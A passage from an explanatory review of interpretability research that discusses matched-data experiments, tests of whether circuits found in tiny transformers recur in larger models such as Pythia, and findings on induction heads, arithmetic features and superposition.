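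Ten million words of conversation from BabyLM gave about 1.37 times as many tokens as ten million words of encyclopaedia text from Britannica. Each corpus had its own tokenizer, and the BabyLM text consists of very short pieces, each with its own start and end markers. The BabyLM models therefore took more optimiser steps over the same number of passes through the data. Vaira and colleagues retrained four of these models, stopping each after as many steps as its Britannica counterpart. Two were large "teacher" models and two were smaller "students", one of which also learned from the teachers' predictions.

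| BabyLM score minus Britannica score, in points | Grammar, same words | Grammar, same steps | Tracking, same words | Tracking, same steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama teacher | +8.19 | +7.46 | −8.38 | −5.61 |
| GPT-2 teacher | +7.73 | +6.53 | −8.02 | −11.14 |
| Student with teachers | +7.07 | +5.53 | −22.27 | −20.70 |
| Student without teachers | +6.88 | +5.81 | −2.97 | +1.28 |

Most of the grammar advantage remained, so extra training was not the main cause. The 9% to 22% of the original advantage that disappeared may not be due to the extra steps, because the control used only one seed and a second seed had shifted some of the original differences by just as much. The tracking result for the student without teachers reversed, as it had with the second seed.

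Even with the number of training steps matched, the BabyLM corpus still had more distinct tokens, so its models made fewer passes over it (2.9 instead of 4 for the Llama teacher, and 4.4 instead of 6 for the others). Vaira and colleagues could have matched both steps and passes by cutting the BabyLM corpus to about 7.3 million words, but then the number of words would have differed. The vocabularies also differed throughout. Because the two corpora differ in style, subject and sentence length as well, no version of this control could show which of these properties helps with grammar.

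Researchers can change the order of training data while keeping everything else the same, which is rarely possible with other properties. In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) trained GPT-2 models on conversations with children, ordered from the youngest child to the oldest, from oldest to youngest, or at random. The words, lengths and repetitions were identical across the three conditions. Average grammar scores were 75.6%, 77.6% and 76.9% respectively, with standard deviations of just over one point across three seeds, so starting with simpler speech gave no advantage.

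All these studies measured the outcome as a test score. To show that the data produced a mechanism, researchers also need to search for that mechanism in the same way in both conditions. *Retrieval Motif Emergence in Small Transformers*, an online write-up of a personal project, attempted this with two-layer models that look up a word's partner in a list of pairs. Three models trained on two-pair lists and then three-pair lists, while three others trained only on three-pair lists. All six developed a retrieval head in the second layer. One further step of the computation passed the project's causal test in all three models in the first group but only one in the second. With so few runs, Fisher's exact test gives *p* = 0.4. The conditions also differed in more than order, since the first group read shorter lists for much of its training.

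### Two sets of parentheses

To test whether depth matters in the parentheses task, a researcher could train models on either the 64 nested strings with a depth of at most 2 or the 64 with a depth of at least 5, using the same 12,952 negatives in each condition. This design matches most other properties automatically. Length and bracket frequency are equal because every string in both sets has seven opening and seven closing brackets. Label balance, repetitions, tokens and optimiser steps are equal because the sets contain the same number of strings.

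The frequency of neighbouring brackets is the first property that fails to match between conditions. Shallow strings often alternate between opening and closing brackets, as in `()()()()()()()`, while deep ones have long runs of the same bracket, as in `((((((()))))))`. The table counts all 429 nested strings by depth and by the number of times `()` occurs.

| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
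| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 35 | 21 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 84 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 45 | 84 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 7 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every string in the shallow set contains `()` at least four times, and every string in the deep set contains it at most three times, so no selection from the two sets can make them match on this count. If only the deep set led models to learn nesting, the cause could be its long runs of identical brackets.

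Using the strings in the column for four occurrences, 84 of depth 3 and 84 of depth 4, avoids this problem. Each string contains `()` four times and `((`, `))` and `)(` three times each, so the two sets have the same count of every neighbouring pair. However, the contrast is much weaker, because the sets differ by only one level of depth. If the models learned the same rule from both sets, a larger difference in depth might still matter.

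The two sets still differ in another way. The running count stays above zero until the last bracket in 35 of the 84 deeper strings, compared with 15 of the 84 shallower ones. This could matter because the nesting rule depends on whether the count drops below zero. Taking 15 such strings and 49 others from each set would remove the difference and leave 64 strings per set. But specifying 64 positives among the negatives takes only about 580 bits, so even the one-layer model could easily memorise them.

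Longer strings make matching much easier. Among strings of 20 brackets that contain `()` exactly five times, 440 have depth 3 and 1,001 have depth 6. A researcher could take 440 of each, or somewhat fewer after matching how often the count returns to zero, and the two sets would still differ in depth by three levels. The researcher could also use a third set of the same size, half shallow and half deep, to test whether mixed data make the outcome depend on the seed, as they did in Qin and colleagues' question task.

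## Testing for the same mechanism in a larger model

Before looking for a tiny model's mechanism in a larger model, a researcher has to decide what would count as finding it. The two models differ in their weights, number of layers and heads, and usually training data, so no circuit in one can be an exact copy of a circuit in the other.

### Five ways to correspond

Trott proposes five axes along which circuits in two models can correspond. The idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers can compare cells by their genes, connections or the stage at which they develop, even though no two brains are identical. Induction heads illustrate each axis.

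| Axis | What corresponds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the parts do | Both models have heads that find an earlier copy of the current token and predict what followed it |
| Developmental | When the parts form | The heads appear after about 2 to 5 billion training tokens |
| Positional | Where the parts are | The heads are at a similar relative depth |
| Relational | How the parts connect to others | A head in an earlier layer marks each token with the one before it |
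| Configurational | The geometry of the weights or activations | The heads' weights lie in the same region of the space of possible weights |

There is evidence that induction heads correspond on the first four axes, but Trott knew of no study of the fifth.

Only the functional axis is strictly necessary. Trott's blog post *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* suggests testing whether knocking out each circuit changes the two models' behaviour in similar ways. The other axes make a claim more specific, and they can give conflicting results.

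Researchers also have to specify whether a claim about a mechanism's position refers to absolute or relative depth. Suppose a head in the second layer of a tiny two-layer model detects bracket violations. In a model with 24 layers, researchers could look for the same head in layer 2 or layer 24, depending on whether the claim is about the second layer or the last.

### Larger models with several seeds

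Testing these claims requires larger models trained more than once. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) extends the Pythia suite to ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Every run has 143,000 steps, covers about 300 billion tokens and comes with 154 saved checkpoints. Each new seed changed both the initial weights and the make-up of the training batches.

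Runs of the same size usually reached similar accuracy, but their answers to individual multiple-choice questions agreed only moderately. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was about 0.5. Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden loss spikes and finished with unusually low accuracy.

The extra seeds are available only for models up to 410 million parameters because larger models cost too much to retrain. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) lists two other model families with independent seeds, DataDecide and Delphi.

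### Heads that attend to the previous token

Trott used nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) to study one of the simplest kinds of head, which attends to the token just before the current one. For a sentence of *n* tokens, each head's score was

*R* = (1/(*n* − 1)) Σ *A*(*i*, *i* − 1), summed from *i* = 2 to *n*,

where *A*(*i*, *i* − 1) is the share of token *i*'s attention that goes to the token before it. A head that always attended to the previous token would score 1. Trott averaged the scores over sentences from ten short stories and followed the highest-scoring head in each model through 16 checkpoints.

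The heads consistently appeared after roughly 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens, in all four model sizes. The curves of two runs had an average correlation of 0.99 when the models were the same size and 0.95 when they were different sizes. In larger models, the heads developed slightly earlier and more steeply, and the best heads reached higher scores.

The strongest head's position varied more than the timing. In the smallest model, the head was in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, and its position was not very consistent across model sizes. The positional results also changed when Trott used a different measure of previous-token attention, but the timing results did not.

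The correlations are less impressive than they look, because any two curves that stay low and then rise in the same interval will correlate strongly. Twelve of the 16 checkpoints come from the first 1,000 steps, so the other four give little detail about what happened just afterwards. All the Pythia models also share a dataset and a batch size, which may be why their timing agrees. A tiny model trained on brackets shares neither, so its step counts would not predict theirs.

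Trott measured only attention and did not remove any heads. The study therefore shows that similar attention patterns develop at similar times, but not that the models use them in the same way.

### Heads that help with word meanings

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied a more complex function: working out which meaning of an ambiguous word applies. For example, "lamb" means food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They measured how much each attention head attended from *lamb* to the word that settles its meaning. They also tested whether the distance between a model's internal vectors for *lamb* in two sentences predicted how closely related people thought the two uses were.

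Rivière and Trott repeated this on nine seeds of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model. In every run, attention to the informative word rose most sharply between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the model's predictions of the human ratings improved at about the same time. The head that attended most to the informative word was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the others. Rivière and Trott write that the nine runs used identical batches, but van der Wal and colleagues report that the batches differed, so the initial weights may not be the only reason the layer varied.

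In these sentences, the informative word always comes right before the noun, so a head that attends to the previous token would also score highly. Rivière and Trott tested for this in the main 14-million-parameter model by adding words in between, as in "friendly sort of lamb". The strongest head then attended mostly to *of*. Another head in the same layer still attended to *friendly*, but it did not attend to the informative word when that word was a verb. They did not repeat these tests on the nine seeds. Since previous-token heads also appear in layers 3 and 4 of this model, the two seed studies may partly have measured the same heads.

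The 410-million-parameter model had several heads that passed both checks, and judged by attention alone, its word-sense heads were better than the small model's. But removing six of its best candidates had only about a thirtieth of the effect of removing the small model's candidates. In the layer that best predicted the human ratings, removing these six did no more harm than removing control heads. Rivière and Trott suggest that other heads can take over, since the larger model has 384 heads and the smaller one has 24.

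### A formal test of equivalence

To compare heads one by one, a researcher must know what to look for. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) instead ask whether two models use the same algorithm, without requiring a description of it. They call two interpretations equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

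Nobody can list every such model, so their test uses a sample. It starts with two models, A and B, and the circuit each uses for the task. The researchers alter parts of each model outside its circuit to produce variants that should still solve the task in the same way as the original. They then measure how well a linear map can convert one model's internal vectors into another's. If A and B use the same algorithm, B should be about as similar to A as A's own variants are.

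Let *p*_A be the share of trials in which a variant of A is at least as similar to A as B is, and *p*_B the corresponding share for B. The score, which they call congruity, is

1 − |*p*_A + *p*_B − 1|.

If both shares are one half, the models can't be told apart and the score is 1. If each model is always closer to its own variants, both shares are 1 and the score is 0. But shares of 1 and 0 also give a perfect score of 1, so it would be safer to report the two shares separately.

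Sun and Toneva first tested the method on transformers whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, and turned each into 100 transformers. Four programs sorted the numbers and two counted them. Transformers built from the same program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflected how closely related two programs were.

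They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with *Mary*. Earlier work, including *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), had located the circuits and reported that the two families use different ones. Average congruity was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other.

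This agrees with the earlier work but is not a strong test, because GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in their training data and many design details, any of which could make their internal vectors less alike. A better test would include two families known to share an algorithm, or two models from one family known to use different algorithms. A researcher must also find the circuit in both models before using the method, so it could only save the work of interpreting the larger circuit.

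### Comparing features up to a rotation

Two models can store the same information in different coordinates. Suppose a model's residual stream had only two numbers, one for a bracket's depth and one for its position in the string. A second model could store depth along one diagonal and position along the other. If its later matrices read the diagonals, it would give the same answers, but someone comparing the models number by number might conclude that they had nothing in common.

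In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) argues that researchers should therefore rotate one model's activations to fit the other's before comparing learned features. Let *A*₀ and *A*₁ be tables of the two models' activations on the same inputs, with the averages subtracted. The best rotation is the orthogonal matrix *R* that minimises ‖*A*₁*R* − *A*₀‖, the overall difference between the tables. (An orthogonal matrix can turn or reflect the activations but not stretch them.)

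McCann tested this on a two-layer model with 104,448 parameters that tracks three types of bracket, and on nine seeds of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one run and used it to reconstruct the activations of another. The measure was explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average. Without rotation, explained variance was below zero at every internal point of the bracket model and at most points in Pythia. With rotation, it rose to between 0.976 and 0.990 in the bracket model and between 0.85 and 0.99 in Pythia.

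These figures make the features look more alike than they are. In the bracket model, the autoencoder also reconstructed random noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98 when the noise had the same averages and correlations as real activations. A high score after rotation may therefore show only that the two sets of activations have similar averages and correlations.

A more demanding test is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia, rotation raised the average correlation from close to zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, but much of the difference remained.

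McCann also reports that the rotations are statistically indistinguishable from random ones, and that about 99% of the features in Pythia's middle layers have a close match in direction without any rotation. These findings are hard to reconcile. The matches had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, but after a random rotation in 512 dimensions, a feature's best match among several thousand others would typically have a similarity below 0.2.

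A causal test gave worse results. McCann had decided in advance that the effects of removing each part of one bracket model should predict the effects in another with a correlation above 0.99. After alignment, the correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, although the models' outputs were almost identical.

A rotation also can't match a tiny model's 64 numbers per token to a larger model's 512. McCann cites work that fits more flexible maps between models of different sizes, but such maps can make unrelated models look alike. Features also vary with the autoencoder's own seed, but *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that the subspaces spanned by the unstable features recur across seeds. It may therefore be safer to compare groups of features than single ones.

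### A procedure for testing transfer

Suppose tiny parentheses models that learn nesting keep a running count in their first layer and use it in their second. A researcher wants to know whether Pythia, which was trained partly on code, also keeps such a count.

Researchers should write down their prediction before they examine the larger model. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) accepts a prediction about how two models compare only if it was calculated before the researchers saw any comparison involving the new models, and it lists every prediction that failed. For the parentheses, the prediction might be that copying the count from a string with an open parenthesis into a run on a balanced string makes Pythia predict a closing parenthesis.

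This effect is a suitable signature because a researcher can measure it in both models, if the tiny model also learns to predict the next bracket. A head number or a training step would not be suitable. Both models should receive the same strings, since *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a circuit identified on one version of a task often fails on another, even within one model.

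Going straight from 6,560 parameters to 410 million would change the size, the data and the task's importance in training at the same time, so if the signature disappeared, we couldn't tell which change was responsible. It is better to enlarge the model first, keeping the parentheses data, and then move to natural text. *Small Enough to Know Everything* (2026) studies delayed generalisation this way, training models with 12,000, 1 million and 50 million parameters on identical data, with 12 runs per condition. A model counts as having generalised only if its test accuracy reaches 70% in two evaluations in a row. Using the same learning rate at every size removes one difference between the conditions, but larger models often need a lower rate, so a failure at 50 million parameters might only mean that training went badly.

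*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) warns that two models can share features that have no causal role in their answers, so the researcher then has to intervene as well as observe. Interventions in larger models need more controls. When Xu removed one random set of heads as a control from a Pythia model with a billion parameters, the model scored 36% on the test, but it averaged 8% across eight other random sets. Xu recommends using at least five random sets when a control has a large or unexpected effect.

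Researchers often estimate the effects of patching from gradients, because patching every part of a large model takes too long. These estimates also need checking. In a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, McCann found a correlation of only 0.05 between the simplest kind of estimate and the measured effects of removing each layer. Averaging the gradient over many intermediate values raised the correlation to 0.98.

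The test should also include a behaviour that should not show the signature. For example, changing the bracket count should not affect Pythia's choice between *is* and *are*. If it does, the intervention has probably damaged the model more broadly.

*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) looks for an early warning of new abilities in the number of dimensions that a model's activations effectively use. This number collapses during training and then partly recovers. As predicted, seven easy tests showed no early warning in the larger Pythia models. In a harder test of logical deduction, the recovery came about 49,000 steps before the ability. But the collapse happened very early in training on the easy tests too, so it would precede any ability that emerges late. A late ability that was not expected to show the warning would have been a more informative negative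 control, because that prediction could have failed.

Finally, the researcher should decide what each possible result would mean. For the ten Pythia runs with 410 million parameters, the plan might look like this:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The models can't predict closing brackets reliably | The mechanism has not been tested |
| Fewer than eight runs show the predicted effect | The prediction failed |
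| At least eight show it, but patching control heads works as well | The effect is real, but the proposed heads are not responsible |
| At least eight show it, but the choice of *is* or *are* also changes | The intervention is not specific enough |
| At least eight show it, and both controls are clean | The functional claim holds for this model and task |

If only half of all such runs had the mechanism, a sample of ten would still include eight or more that had it about 5% of the time. The two outlier runs belong in the count unless the plan excluded unstable runs from the start.

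### When there is one seed and the data are secret

For most large models, researchers can't choose among training runs like this. Even the Pythia suite has no comparable set of seeds for its models above 410 million parameters, and commercial developers rarely disclose their training data. If a model's weights are public, a researcher can still intervene on it to find out whether that particular model has the mechanism. Without the weights, the researcher can test only the model's behaviour, which several different mechanisms could produce.

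One training run of the larger model cannot show how often training would produce the mechanism. If the mechanism is missing, the cause could be the model's size, its data, its post-training or an unusual seed. Without saved checkpoints, researchers also cannot study how the mechanism develops during training.

Secret training data also make generalisation harder to study. A large model might reject all 3,003 diagnostic strings because it is biased towards the nesting rule over the counting rule, or because its training data included thousands of explanations of how brackets work. Nobody outside the company that trained it could establish whether the data were ambiguous between the two rules, or retrain the model on a matched dataset. Testing models from ten companies would not solve this, because the models would differ in too many ways at once. Trott adds that the available models are not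 a representative sample of possible models, since companies and researchers built them for their own purposes.

Trott argues that even if automated tools could soon find the circuits in each new model directly, without inferring anything from a smaller one, researchers would still need a way to describe how all those circuits resemble one another and to explain why they differ.

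## Which findings have carried over to larger models

Induction heads are probably the best-known mechanism to have carried over from tiny models to large ones. Researchers at Anthropic first described them in two-layer attention-only models, whose weights they could interpret almost completely. The heads are also easy to find in larger models, but it is harder to show how much they contribute to those models' behaviour.

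### Induction heads

Suppose each word is one token, and a model reading a story that mentions *Ms Okafor* has just reached *Ms* for the second time. At *Okafor*, a head in an early layer has copied in the identity of the previous token, *Ms*. At the second *Ms*, an induction head in a later layer produces a query that matches this copied information, so it attends to *Okafor* and raises its score as the next token. The same two heads work for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training, so they do more than store common phrases.

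Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. They defined in-context learning as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and measured it as the gap between the loss at the 50th token and the loss at the 500th. In models with two or more layers, the gap grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 in a short window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training, and induction heads appeared in the same window. A gap of 0.4 means that the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. The final gap was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters.

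The researchers rated their own evidence as follows.

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The strongest causal evidence comes from ablations in small attention-only models, where removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The researchers did not ablate heads in their full-scale models because it would have taken too much compute. A model with 1,000 times as many parameters has about ten times as many heads, and each test takes about 1,000 times as much compute, so a full set of ablations takes about 10,000 times as much.

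For the large models, the argument therefore rests mainly on timing. Each of the 34 models was trained only once, and models trained on the same dataset read it in the same order, which may be partly why their timing agreed. Olsson and colleagues also note that a large model can contain other pairs of cooperating heads, which could form during the same part of training and account for much of the in-context learning.

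Some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model did more than copy. One that could repeat random tokens also attended to the matching words when a text switched between English, French and German. Another matched made-up sentences by their pattern and put about 65% of its attention on the right earlier examples. These cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how often such heads behave this way.

The two-head mechanism also has more than one version. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of another version in GPT-2. In this version, the early head finds the previous *Ms* and copies its position in the text, and the later head moves that position forward by one and attends there. A test on repeated random tokens would identify both kinds of induction head but could not tell them apart.

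*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has since added causal evidence from models trained on ordinary text. In Pythia, the ability to repeat a string appeared as previous-token and copying heads formed, and it depended on both kinds of head. This supports the mechanism in models with MLPs, but does not show how much of in-context learning the mechanism explains.

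In-context learning may not have a single main mechanism. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 2.42 million parameters on sequences in which a hidden rule turns each list of five numbers into the next. Each text switched between several sequences, with a label showing which one was resuming. To predict the first list after a label, the model had to identify the sequence from the label alone, but for the next list it could also use the numbers. The model learned to continue a resumed sequence well before it learned to restart one, and it used separate circuits for the two tasks.

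Daniels and colleagues tested saved copies of OLMo, an open language model, on a translation task. Like the toy model, OLMo learned to continue an answer before it learned to begin one, but this order alone does not show that OLMo uses separate circuits for the two.

### Skills that appear suddenly and by chance

Zhao and colleagues found that the random seed can determine whether a small model learns to count or add at greater lengths. They saw a similar split after partly reinitialising a Qwen model. Baherwani and colleagues looked for the same randomness in ordinary pretraining, using the Pythia models with ten runs per size. They tested each skill with a single prompt, such as a string followed by the same string without its last token. They counted a model as having the skill if its most likely next token was correct.

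All ten runs at 160 million and 410 million parameters learned to repeat the string, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the step varied between seeds. The probability of the correct token usually jumped between two consecutive checkpoints.

To find the cause of a jump, the researchers compared the first copy that had the skill with the copy just before it. They ran the earlier copy on the prompt, replacing each head's attention weights in turn with those from the later copy. They kept the 16 heads that helped most, excluding heads whose only change was to attend more to the first token. Patching in all 16 attention patterns at once recovered most of the difference. The rest of the earlier copy could evidently already use patterns that its heads had not yet learned.

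This is good evidence, with two reservations. Once training is under way, the saved copies are 1,000 steps apart, so the result only requires the rest of the model to have been ready slightly early. The researchers also chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used for the test. When they repeated the search with other strings in the largest models, any two sets of 16 heads shared an average of 6 of the 26 distinct heads they contained between them. That is nearly five times the overlap expected by chance, but many heads still mattered for only one string.

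Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues used synthetic tasks to study what makes a pattern hard to learn. In the linear-map task, a one-layer model reads 16 random bits and outputs 16 more. Each output bit is 1 if an odd number of three particular input bits are 1. The loss stayed flat for long stretches between sudden drops. At one drop the researchers examined, two heads had just begun to attend to the right three bits for one output. Models trained with different seeds learned the outputs in different orders.

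The difficulty depended on how many of the input bits mattered. With eight input bits, the models could learn the task however many were relevant. With 16, learning was hardest when about half were relevant, and with 32, the models learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless only one bit or all 32 mattered. This fits the idea that heads have to search for the right combination of bits. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose eight out of 16, and about 601 million ways to choose 16 out of 32.

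The cellular-automaton task isolates the effect of length. Each new cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row, so the pattern is always simple, but it is harder to find in longer rows. With 512 cells per row, no model made any progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers biased the attention towards those three cells, learning began after about 100 steps, whatever the length of the row.

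More attention heads helped on both synthetic tasks, but the effect of depth did not carry over even from one task to the other. Extra layers improved performance on cellular automata with several rules but gave no benefit on the linear map, where models with eight or twelve layers failed.

Sudden, seed-dependent learning also occurs in pretrained models of up to 410 million parameters, at least for simple skills. The explanation based on length and sparsity is less certain, because the relevant position in the synthetic tasks is always the same, whereas for an induction head it depends on the content of the text. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that content-dependent patterns may behave differently.

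The researchers also tried using synthetic data to speed up the training of a larger model. They trained 160-million-parameter models on about 30 million tokens of interleaved brackets and then on 10 billion tokens of web text. These models learned to complete a repeated word sooner than models trained without the brackets, even counting the extra training, but showed no consistent gain in continuing numbered lists. The experiment used four seeds, which the researchers consider too few for a firm conclusion.

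### Arithmetic

Tiny models trained on modular addition place numbers on circles and add them by rotation. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found similar periodic patterns in how pretrained models represent numbers. The models used low-frequency patterns to approximate the size of the answer and high-frequency ones to determine properties such as whether it was even. Models trained from scratch only on addition learned just the low-frequency patterns and were less accurate. Giving such a model the number embeddings of a pretrained one restored its performance.

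Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argued that three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters use the clock algorithm. Each model represents a number *a* by its size and by its position on four circles:

*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A line combined with a circle makes a helix. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, attention heads bring the helices for *a* and *b* to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for *a* + *b*, and later layers turn it into an answer. When the researchers replaced the real values with values from the helix formula, the model usually still gave the same answer. However, they could not isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines that defines the clock.

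Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had studied some of the same models and reached a different conclusion. They found that about 200 neurons per layer were enough for most arithmetic in Llama3-8B, and they could assign 91% of the most important neurons to a simple rule. One neuron, for example, responded to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. For "226 − 68 =", several such neurons each add a little to the score of 158. The researchers called the whole collection a "bag of heuristics".

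The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 4 follows a simple rule, and its response also repeats with period 10. The disagreement is partly about whether many such neurons working together should be called an algorithm.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested the tiny-model explanation more directly. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. Months repeat every 12, and the model represents their names on a circle, so based on the tiny models we would expect it to add by rotating around that circle. Instead it calculates 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February.

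Patching supports this account in both directions. Copying the internal result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months tends to produce *February*. Copying the result for six months after August into an ordinary addition tends to produce 14, or sometimes 114. When the model got a question about months wrong, such as twenty months after October, copying its internal result into an addition still revealed the correct sum in 63% of the interventions. The model had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

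In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, do most of the adding. Removing them lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the layer lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For a sum of 14, the group with period 2 indicates an even number and the group with period 5 indicates a remainder of 4 after division by 5. Removing the two neurons with period 2 moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours. As in the tiny models, combining several periods widens the right answer's margin over wrong answers.

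Periodic features and the way they combine carried over to the larger model, but modular addition in the task's own period did not. The finding comes from one model, and Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model converts the sum into a month.

Finding waves in a model does not show that the model uses them. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text. They then tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect), the classifier scored 85 on embeddings from a 300-million-parameter transformer. It stayed at chance on embeddings from an LSTM trained on the same data, although the LSTM's peak at period 10 was larger.

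The transformer's usable features depended on which numbers appeared in which texts. When the researchers swapped the numbers in each text with those from another text, the transformer's score fell to 29. When they replaced every number with a random one, keeping only the overall frequencies, the score fell to chance. The peaks barely changed in either case.

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers on addition alone. With numbers of up to nine digits, the tokenizer split long numbers into blocks of three digits, so each block of the answer was a sum modulo 1,000. The models learned periods of 2, 5 and 10, while in base 15 they learned 3, 5 and 15. With sums up to 999, each number was a single token and the model did not have to use remainders. Of two runs with the AdamW optimiser, one learned to add and the other never generalised. The failure of models trained without pretraining in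 the earlier study by Zhou and colleagues may therefore depend on how the numbers were split into tokens.

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates each carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the estimate for the hundreds column would be 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1. A little noise would not change the carry at 1.51, but at 0.99 it could turn a carry of 0 into 1. This would explain why the model's errors are often off by one and cluster where the estimate is close to a whole number.

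The most recent of these studies, *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026), found that better periodic representations did not prevent accuracy from collapsing on additions with more digits than those in training, so a model can have the right geometry for numbers without having a procedure that works at any length. These studies all tested models that give the answer directly, so they do not explain how a model adds when it writes out the steps.

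### Superposition

In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first is active, with a value of 1, reading off all three gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the correct values. When the first two are both active with a value of 1, reading off either gives only 0.5. This works well as long as the features are rarely active together.

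*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first demonstrated superposition in small trained networks. It also suggested why single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, and why a list of directions longer than the list of neurons might be easier to interpret. Researchers at Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to build such lists, called feature dictionaries, for a one-layer transformer in 2023 and for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in 2024. In both models, they found many features that people could interpret. These results are evidence for superposition in large models, but not for any particular list of features, because large dictionaries change considerably when researchers refit them with a new random seed.

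Superposition also affects the weights that connect features. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on English text and code. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens but represents each token as a vector of only 256 numbers. Its direct path from input to output therefore produces 16.8 million token-to-token effects from two matrices with about 2.1 million numbers in total. The model cannot set each effect separately, so learning a useful connection may create others that serve no purpose. The anti-induction models did not have this problem on their direct path, because their vectors had more numbers than there were letters.

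One such connection appears when the model completes ACETYLCHOLINE. The token after *IN* should be *E*, but the largest weight on the direct path from *IN* points to *utions*. That token never follows *IN* in the training data, so the weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. Turner and colleagues call this an interference weight, and other parts of the model usually outweigh it.

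To look for interference throughout the model, they replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a small network that imitates it using 4,096 more interpretable features. They then calculated the direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million in all, and measured two properties. A connection's helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove it. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the output probabilities, for better or worse, which they estimated as

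½ × the average variance of *a* under *p*,

where *a* is the amount the connection adds to each output score and *p* is the model's probability for each token. A connection that adds the same amount to every score has no effect, and one that promotes only wildly improbable tokens has very little.

Removing the 70% of connections with the lowest effectiveness raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, but large weights could be helpful, harmful or irrelevant, so a weight's size was a poor guide to whether it helped. Nearly half of a random sample of connections helped at least slightly on average. Removing interference would therefore still leave far more helpful connections than the original model has parameters, rather than the sparse, readable circuit the researchers had hoped for.

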